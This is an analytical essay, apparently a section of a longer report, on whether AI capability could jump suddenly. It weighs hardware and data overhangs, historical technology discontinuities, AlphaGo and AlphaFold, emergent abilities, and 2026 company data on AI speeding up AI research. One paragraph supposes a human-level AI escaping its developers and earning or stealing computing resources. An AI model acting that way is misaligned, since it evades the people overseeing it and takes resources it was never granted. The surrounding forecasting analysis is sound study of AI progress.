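AI research could be such a task. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people are behind recent progress, and argues that a similar number of human-level AI workers would speed up research substantially. Even if the first system able to do research unaided needed a hundred times as many tokens per task as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5, OpenAI's capacity for running models in 2025 would have supported 70,000 of these workers, seven times the combined staff of the leading companies. So although first versions tend to be feeble, as the Wrights' Flyer was, a feeble first AI researcher could still have a large effect immediately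 if there were enough hardware to run it on.

However, the same hardware makes earlier, worse versions useful. A laboratory with millions of copies can give a problem to a thousand of them and keep the best answer, so a system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is already worth running. With more spare computing power, a bad version becomes useful sooner and the change is more gradual. The exceptions are tasks where good answers are hard to recognise, or where a thousand poor attempts never produce a good one.

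The reply is also weaker if the new software gets much more out of extra computing power. Suppose existing systems stop improving once they have used ten times the usual computing power on a problem, while a new one keeps improving up to ten thousand times. A laboratory could concentrate its existing chips on a few important problems, and its best results would suddenly improve. AI Impacts accepts that extra hardware could cause a jump if the chance to use it appeared suddenly, but knows of no reason to expect this without a breakthrough somewhere else, such as a new learning algorithm.

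OpenAI's o1 was a real but milder case. It could use far more computing time on a single question than earlier models could. Its results in mathematics improved with the extra time, but the improvement was steady, and competitors had similar models within months.

Long thinking also reduces the number of copies that can run at once. If the first system to match the best human experts needs ten thousand times as much computing power per task, the same hardware could run 700 workers instead of 7 million. That number would then rise as developers reduced the computing power needed per task, which would again spread the effect over time.

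### How much computing power is left to claim

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between running models and research in 2025, after giving more to research in 2024. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* implies that Anthropic spent $2.7 billion on running models in 2025 and $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. Most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. So the end of a training run doesn't leave a huge cluster idle, because the company has other work for the chips.

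AI agents also account for much of the work done by the chips that run models. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents were using 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026, against 1.4 trillion for people. More than 85 per cent of the agents' tokens were stored text that they were rereading, so the figures exaggerate how much new work the agents did.

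In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens was growing 3.4-fold. Anthropic had begun to cut its customers' quotas at busy times. There was still some spare capacity, since Nvidia's newest chips alone could have produced all the world's tokens if they ran a large open model and the requests were not too long.

Companies other than the leading AI developers hold a larger reserve of computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Smaller companies used some of the rest, and some was used to recommend posts and advertisements, generate video, or do research in biology and robotics. A company with much better software could try to take over this computing power.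 Anthropic has done so on a small scale by renting xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another for up to $15 billion a year.

Chips that are already running models also have unused capacity. Epoch AI assumed that in 2025 such chips achieved only 5 to 30 per cent of their maximum calculating speed, mostly because they wait for data to arrive from memory. A modest change in software can put some of this capacity to use. In speculative decoding, for instance, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2, and most big providers probably use it already.

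The table compares these reserves for OpenAI at the end of 2025, when it had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s out of roughly 16 million in operation. Its computing power had been growing about fourfold a year.

| What OpenAI would have to do | Increase in copies | Time to gain as much from ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| Run models on all its research chips | 2 times | 6 months |
| Take over every AI chip in the world | 9 times | 19 months |
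| Use each chip's full calculating speed | 3 to 20 times | 10 to 26 months |

All three together would multiply the number of copies by roughly 60 to 380, equal to three to four years of growth. That would be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, though no company could achieve it in one step, because it would have to give up research, outbid everyone else and write software that never waits for memory. The number of copies is also a poor measure of what any one of them can do.

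A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* suggested that a human-level AI could also earn or steal the resources it needs, but thought this would matter only to a tiny project, not a well-funded one. The leading companies are now well funded. An AI that escaped from a small group with a few hundred chips could gain far more than ninefold, but only if that group had first built something the leaders had not.

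The hardware overhang could also grow again. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough agents around the clock to match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. They warn of a glut if demand fails to keep up. Chips could also pile up if developers stopped improving their models for several years while factories kept producing chips. In either case, a great deal of computing capacity would be idle when better software arrived.

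### What is left to read

The same commenter on *Superintelligence 6* thought that both overhangs had probably been used up already and could happen only once. The first judgement was premature, since AI's use of chips and digital text surged years later. That error is a reason to be cautious about making the same claim today.

Still, the content overhang has shrunk, because leading models have already trained on much of what is freely available online. Developers publish few details of their training data, so outsiders can't say exactly what share of the written record they have used. The unused part includes private messages, company records and unscanned archives. Much of it might be valuable, but getting it takes permission, money or years of scanning, and new software wouldn't quickly change that.

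The knowledge that models fail to learn from text they have already seen may be a bigger reserve. If somebody found an algorithm that could learn from as few examples as a person needs, models could suddenly learn more from existing text. The chips OpenAI used to run models in 2025 could process 19 trillion tokens a day, enough to read 10 trillion words of training text in about a day, although learning from the text would take more computing than reading it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that fast reading matters only if such a breakthrough in design comes first.

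### An overhang as the last enabling change

Developers can check fairly easily whether a software change has put idle computing power or existing knowledge to use. They can measure how many tokens a chip produces, or how much a model learns from a given amount of text, before and after the change.

An overhang also explains why a late change would have a larger effect than an early one. For example, the software of 2025 would have achieved little on the computers of 2005. But an overhang does not explain why the software comes late. Explaining that requires another candidate, such as a missing learning algorithm that is hard to find.

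Running a new system on existing chips could have a large effect if the system can do something valuable that its predecessors could not do at all. Otherwise, those chips allow a one-time increase in the number of copies, which ordinary growth would bring within a few years anyway. Once a system has used up the overhang, any further gains would have to come from the self-improvement loop.

The main reason to doubt a sudden jump is that partial versions of the software can use the same chips and books. Software that uses half of an overhang gets about half of the benefit, and developers who are short of computing power have a strong incentive to write it before the full version.

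## How often a single advance has produced a jump

For each proposed last change, a partial version should bring much of the benefit earlier, which weakens the case for a sudden jump. If the same is true of technology in general, historical records should show few cases of a single advance putting a technology decades ahead of its trend.

### Jumps in 38 trends

The largest search for such jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The group collected technologies in which progress might have jumped, looked for measures with enough historical data, and extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential.

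Korzekwa (2020) gives the example of suspension bridges in *Description vs simulated prediction*. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres, which would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

Of the 38 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), 20 had at least one jump worth more than ten years of progress, and 15 had one worth more than a hundred. Many of these jumps are doubtful because the data were sparse or the earlier trend was erratic. Grace judged that only ten events had clearly broken with the past trend by more than a hundred years of progress. These events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent.

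| Advance | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
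| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of mass | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

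A typical technology is less likely to jump than the 32 per cent figure suggests, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound. In any given year, the average trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large, clear jump. Still, Grace thought afterwards that jumps were more common than she had previously believed, and an earlier AI Impacts review had called their base rate "extremely low".

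### What produced the large jumps

Some of the jumps happened because a technology had been improving steadily but could not yet compete. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But a nonstop Atlantic crossing requires a range of about 1,600 miles, and early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet. By the time aeroplanes had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the liners, so the transatlantic speed record jumped in a single day after sixteen years of gradual gains in aeroplane speed.

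Missiles followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to do so was certain to be far faster than aeroplanes. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have forecast the jump. An AI that has to reach some minimum ability before it can do research alone might likewise start out far ahead of earlier systems, but people who tracked its component skills would have some warning.

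Jumps were also much more common in measures of a product's features, such as the size of a ship. The study included 16 of these, which averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, against 0.7 for everything else. A builder can often push one feature to an extreme by giving up others. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds. The Paris Gun fired shells 42 kilometres into the air, but they were small and too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The first transatlantic telegraph worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

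None of the three measures of overall value jumped, but three is a small sample and overall value is hard to measure. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on what people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and there are many small ones to find. A score on one AI test is more like a ship's size than its value to its owner, so we should expect such scores to jump occasionally.

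Large jumps often marked the start of faster growth. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After YBa2Cu3O7 took it from around 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress soon afterwards.

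### The case of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best historical example for someone who believes in a last enabling change. Per unit of mass, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress on the earlier trend, or over 3,000 years under other ways of extending the trend.

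Nuclear weapons meet the four requirements. The change was an explosive chain reaction in uranium or plutonium. It came late because nobody knew about nuclear fission until the end of 1938. Its effect was enormous from the first use, unlike that of the first aeroplane. Half a critical mass can't sustain a chain reaction, so it produces no nuclear explosion.

AI Impacts attributes the size of the jump to the gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei, not to the threshold. A chain reaction could release so much energy because the nuclei already held it. Someone who expects AI to jump at a similar threshold also has to argue that a comparable store of untapped capability exists.

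Nor was the change small. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Largely for this reason, it is unclear whether the first bombs were a cheaper way to produce an explosion. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates these costs for the energy of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | About $10,500 |
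| Early nuclear bombs, cost of one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including the cost of the project | $111,000 |

The comparison is rough and favours the older explosives, since their figures include only the explosive material and not the rest of the bomb. Cost per ton also doesn't reflect that one aircraft could now destroy a city, which was much of what made the new weapon important. Similarly, an expensive AI that was no better value than hiring people might still do things that no number of people could.

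### Fifty technologies from a list

Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list to avoid the selection problem, since the list's editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Sempere read about each technology and judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps counted as big, so 24 per cent of the technologies had a big jump.

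Sempere's rate of big jumps is far above the "extremely low" base rate in AI Impacts' earlier review, but below the 32 per cent in its finished study. The two percentages aren't really comparable, because AI Impacts started with likely candidates and applied a strict numerical test, while Sempere started with a nearly arbitrary list and relied on personal judgement. If, as Sempere guesses, only a third of the big jumps on that list would pass the stricter test, the rate falls to 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

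A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study offered a check on that guess. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies and found jumps in three, all large and clear. Sempere had listed seven of the eight as plausible big jumps. So the looser standard seems to yield about twice as many jumps, though eight cases are too few to be sure.

Whether printing counts as a jump depends on the measure. Sempere counts Gutenberg's press as a big one. AI Impacts found that book prices fell sharply after the press, but they had apparently fallen about as sharply not long before, when paper replaced parchment. The clearest effect was on the growth of book production, which had been doubling every 104 years before the press and doubled every 43 years after it.

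For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to a 30 per cent chance of a large, clear jump at some point in its development, but admitted having no principled method for choosing the number. A jump at any point is also a much broader event than a jump near human level. Sempere added that such rates might apply only while humans do the research. No technology in either sample took over the work of improving itself, so the samples provide little evidence about a self-improvement loop. They are more useful for estimating the chance that people will stumble on a missing algorithm.

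### AlphaGo and the hardware behind it

AI Impacts measured only two trends in AI, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts the largest jump in computer chess, in 2008, at four years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image recognition contest led much of the field to adopt deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two years of results.

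AlphaGo's advance looks more sudden. DeepMind's 2016 paper gives an Elo rating of 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the best commercial Go program, and 3,140 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. That gap of about 1,200 points corresponds to odds of roughly a thousand to one in a single game. Five months later, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

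Just before the match with Lee, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that much of the difference came from resources. DeepMind ran AlphaGo on as many as 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. He found no other Go program that used more than about 36 processors, though Facebook's did use 64 graphics chips. DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's had one or two. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo's rating was only about 2,200, and Brundage thought the latest version of a rival program, Zen, might have been as good.

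On those figures, extra hardware accounts for more than three-quarters of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone. The algorithm may still have been important, because nobody tested whether Crazy Stone would have improved as much on the same machines.

The jump was moderate by the standard of past progress. DeepMind's paper equates about 230 points with one amateur rank, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that Go programs had been gaining about one rank a year, so AlphaGo was roughly five years ahead of that trend. Bostrom thought a program might take a decade to beat the world champion, but the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in 2011 and forecast superhuman play in four years, which was one year off.

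Progress remained faster than it had been before AlphaGo. By January 2017 AlphaGo's rating had reached 4,858, and its gain in the 15 months after beating Fan was larger than its original lead over Crazy Stone. Another version, AlphaGo Zero, then surpassed it without learning from any human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, used one method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Some people consider the ability to play several games with the same system a separate jump, but AI Impacts questions whether anyone had put much effort into that before.

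A counterfactual in Brundage's analysis gives the most support to the case for a jump. He thinks that if DeepMind had started 10 or 20 years later, the same algorithms might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one leap, because the hardware would have been so much better. That would have been a true overhang, but it didn't happen because people tried the method about as soon as computers were fast enough to make it worthwhile.

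### AlphaFold 2 and the baseline problem

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It competed in CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and about 90 is comparable with a laboratory measurement. In the hardest category, the best team's typical score was about 40 in 2016, after a decade without a clear upward trend. The first AlphaFold raised it to about 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020.

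The size of AlphaFold 2's jump in 2020 depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. At the pace of the flat decade before 2018, the same progress would have taken centuries, or more. But between 2016 and 2018 the score rose by about 9.5 points a year. At that rate, the 28 points that AlphaFold 2 gained in two years would have taken three, which puts it one year ahead of the trend.

DeepMind's first AlphaFold was a partial version of AlphaFold 2 and had already achieved about two-fifths of the total gain. There is also little sign of a single decisive insight. When DeepMind removed parts of AlphaFold 2 one at a time, most removals lowered its accuracy only slightly.

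DeepMind has not published the project's budget. The final training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips, which was modest for a large technology company. But more than 30 people signed the paper, far more than most university laboratories could assign to one program. As with AlphaGo, a wealthy company had concentrated on a problem that small teams had been working on. Christiano expected heavy investment to remove this kind of opportunity in general AI.

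### Abilities that appear as models grow

GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest language model before it, but its skill at predicting text stayed close to the existing trend, as commenters on Sempere's post noted. Specific abilities seemed to improve less steadily. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at that size. If abilities can appear like this without warning, the next increase in size might bring a decisive ability.

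Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and it earns a point only if all ten are correct. Its score is then p^10:

| Accuracy per digit | Share of answers entirely correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
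| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, a steady improvement in accuracy can look like a long period of no progress followed by a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its measured progress became smooth. In a large public collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Schaeffer and colleagues also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain sudden abilities by choosing a similar measure.

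This explains the curves but doesn't show that they are harmless. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a research project with one fatal error may be worthless. If a project needs a hundred correct steps in a row, a system that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will finish about one project in 170. At 99 per cent it will finish more than a third, and at 99.9 per cent about nine in ten. A small final gain in reliability could therefore have a large practical effect, though people could see it coming if they measured individual steps. The effect would also come gradually if the system could catch and repair its own mistakes.

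Later work has revived part of the original claim. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predict text instead of by size, and found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until prediction reached a certain level, even on a smooth measure. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning small models on a task makes the ability appear earlier, and used this to predict when models without that fine-tuning would gain it. In the best cases, they could do this using models trained with a quarter of the computing power at which the ability appears, which is about a year's notice if training runs keep growing fourfold a year. None of these thresholds has involved a general jump in ability.

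### Sudden learning within a training run

"Grokking" is a different kind of sudden improvement, in which a network that seems to have only memorised its examples starts to generalise after much more training. Power and colleagues (2022) discovered it in small networks that learned arithmetic on a closed set of numbers, like the hours on a clock. On one task, a network got nearly all its training examples right within a thousand steps, but took close to a million to do as well on examples it had not seen.

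Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network had learned to add numbers by turning them into rotations around a circle. The network developed this method gradually while its test score barely moved, and the score rose only as the network got rid of the answers it had memorised. The researchers could track this hidden progress only after they understood the finished method. Unlike Fermi's team, AI developers usually don't know in advance what to measure.

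So a network may still be learning while its test score is flat. But grokking is weak evidence that general intelligence could rise suddenly. It typically requires a small set of examples that the network sees thousands of times, and adding more examples shortens or removes the delay before the test score rises. Large language models see most of their text only once or a few times.

In a closer parallel, Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied how language models learn to continue patterns from earlier in a text. The circuits responsible form within a brief period of training, and the models abruptly get better at using context. But this happens early in training, so every model that a developer finishes already has the ability. A sudden change during training causes a jump between successive released models only if all earlier training runs ended before that change occurred.

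### A few innovations, spread over years

Most progress may come from a few ideas, even if it looks smooth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models and found that together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested contributed less than another tenfold gain.

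The largest part of the rest came from the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that nearly all language models now use. Its advantage over the previous leading design, the LSTM, grows with computing power. Including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 6,930-fold gain. At the scale of recent large models, the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data account for about nine-tenths of the improvement.

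This is good evidence that one idea can matter far more than a hundred others, but the benefit came gradually. Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the old one on small computers, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. It will be 64 times as efficient once computers are 100,000 times as powerful. The transformer raised the growth rate in roughly this way. It also had a partial forerunner in the attention mechanism, its central component, which researchers had been adding to older designs since 2014.

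If someone found a similar idea now, the big computers would already exist, so the whole 64-fold gain could arrive in one training run instead of over many years. At the average pace of the 22,000-fold estimate, that gain would equal about four and a half years of progress in algorithms.

A discovery of this kind is the most plausible way for a single idea to cause a jump in AI, although developers would probably notice its advantage before the jump happened. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing small models of different sizes, and a laboratory could run the same comparison before committing to a large model.

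### Recent records

Epoch AI's capability index shows faster progress but no sudden jump. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's four-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol amounts to a little over three months of progress. Because the index averages many tests, it can hide a jump in one ability, but it should show a jump in general capability.

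Scores on individual tests have risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent at the start of September.

Claude Opus 5 falls in the middle of this apparent jump. The climb is fairly regular if we convert the scores to odds, as with chess ratings. The odds roughly tripled every month, both from March to July and from July to September. But three results are too few to establish a trend, and the conversion is only approximate because the score also reflects how efficiently a system plays. The test is also new, so there is no earlier trend to compare the results with, and its designers chose tasks that existing systems could hardly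 do, so almost any real progress will look steep.

The result that most resembles a last small change came from the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context window. The model's weights were the same both times. Expressed as odds, the score rose from less than 2:1 to about 1,000:1.

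A modest addition can evidently take a system from middling to nearly perfect on a particular test, once its other abilities are good enough. This would be evidence of a leap in effective intelligence only if the same addition brought comparable gains on many unrelated tasks, which the ARC-AGI-3 result can't show. Results for older models using the new software would also help. If those models improve nearly as much, the addition is valuable by itself and somebody could have made it earlier. If they hardly improve, its effect depends on abilities that developers built up over several generations of models, as Bostrom imagined for his late insight.

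## How strong the feedback in AI research is now

Estimating the feedback gain, k, requires measuring how much AI contributes to AI research. Benchmark scores show how fast AI is improving, but not how much of that improvement AI causes. Most of the available figures on AI's contribution date from 2026 and come from AI companies, so outsiders can check few of them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

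In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to estimate Claude's share. Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, it doesn't imply a large gain in speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

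Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Its best model made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, described how coding at the company had changed. People first wrote all the code themselves, then used chatbots for short snippets, and now use agents that write entire files. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's warning that this figure overstates the gain in productivity. The median estimate among Anthropic's staff was a fourfold gain.

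Lines of code are a poor measure of judgement, so Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for models from 2025.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. The company watches for a doubling because that is a threshold in its safety policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the same card put the overall speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

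On 6 September, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agents would have failed alone.

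OpenAI's spending on agents has grown. According to a chart reproduced by Willison, the median OpenAI researcher used almost no agent time in February 2026 and about $600 worth a day by late August. In July the company reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company short of chips wouldn't spend so much on agents unless it expected to benefit, but these figures don't measure the benefit.

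### Large gains on small parts

Making one program 52 times faster speeds up AI research by much less than that, because the program is a small part of the work. Even if it made up half of the work, the overall gain would be just under twofold, by Amdahl's law.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the likely result a "growth spurt". Progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows because the other parts haven't kept up. Some parts also have little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's calculating capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

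As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became the slowest step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The size of a gain also depends on how much improvement remains after earlier work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly strips the low branches, but this is little evidence of how well it will do higher up.

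The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, shows how hard it is to find improvements once the easy ones are gone. Contestants made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, an average gain of about 4.4 per cent each. METR estimated that people had spent roughly 16 hours on each 1 per cent gain, mostly on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and let them spend up to $10,000 on computing. The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. The company Prime Intellect has had more success with a large automated search, in which it says agents beat its human baseline.

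Anthropic's training-code task stayed the same between 2025 and 2026, so the rise from 3 to 52 is good evidence that its models got much better at this kind of work. But the rise is a poor guide to how much the models speed up research on programs that experts have already spent years improving.

### Agents with a real research question

Most tests of AI research skill use tasks that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents do when success can't be reduced to a number. It uses the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the AI conference NeurIPS, whose authors agreed to share them. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

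An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for the model, further credit for graphics chips, and full web access. The answers weren't online, so it couldn't look them up. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed. The authors gave one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents proposed directions much like those the human researchers took, then rejected them based on small data sets they had made up or picked by hand. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

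The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these weaknesses because ordinary peer review is so unreliable. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Repeating the experiment on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same faults, so the original software probably did not cause them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

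The results fit OpenAI's description of an intern better than they fit Anthropic's 64 per cent figure. Choosing the better of two next steps may be much easier than noticing, three days into a project, that the whole approach is wrong.

### A calculation of the loop's strength

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, asks whether the feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Its condition, slightly simplified, is

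r × c × e > 1

Here r is the returns to research, c is how much a more efficient algorithm raises capability, and e is how much extra capability raises research effort. Their product plays much the same role as the feedback gain, k. Cunningham and his colleagues measure capability in points on Epoch AI's capability index.

They take r to be 1 because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also tripled. They estimate c at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. This assumes that a gain in efficiency helps as much as an equally large increase in training computation.

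There is almost no direct evidence for e, but given the other two values, it would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

They then roughly estimate the real figure. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9 per cent per point. On these numbers the product is about 0.56, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

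That result could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies only to labour, and research depends on computing power too. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies the total by only about 1.6. But algorithms may be improving faster than threefold a year, since estimates that cover every stage of training range from 3.5 to 10 times.

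Changing just these two assumptions, and leaving the rest alone, gives the following values for the strength of the loop, where 1 is the threshold:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | If labour is all of research effort | If labour is a third of it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5 times | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 10 times | 1.18 | 0.39 |

So the same method can put the feedback loop at a fifth of the strength it needs or already past the threshold. The extremes are less likely than the middle. For example, the tenfold figure may reflect research spending that the calculation leaves out, and including that spending would lower r again. But nobody outside the companies has the data to rule out either extreme.

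The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the current figure is probably higher. AI gave researchers far more help between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-1 and GPT-2. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Another doubt is that some new algorithms outperform older ones only on larger computers, as the transformer did. The economists describe an extreme case in which better algorithms do nothing once they have outpaced the available computing power. In that case, the loop would pass its threshold for a while, then stall until somebody built more data centres.

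### The case for a weak loop

The futurist and author Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2 of the threshold, close to the lowest figure in the table. He still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

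Naam bases much of his case on the companies' own charts. He reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short stretches of research. He also argues that each increase in capability should accelerate progress less than the one before, and that faster progress will require exponentially more chips and money. At the time, he saw no sign that overall progress was speeding up.

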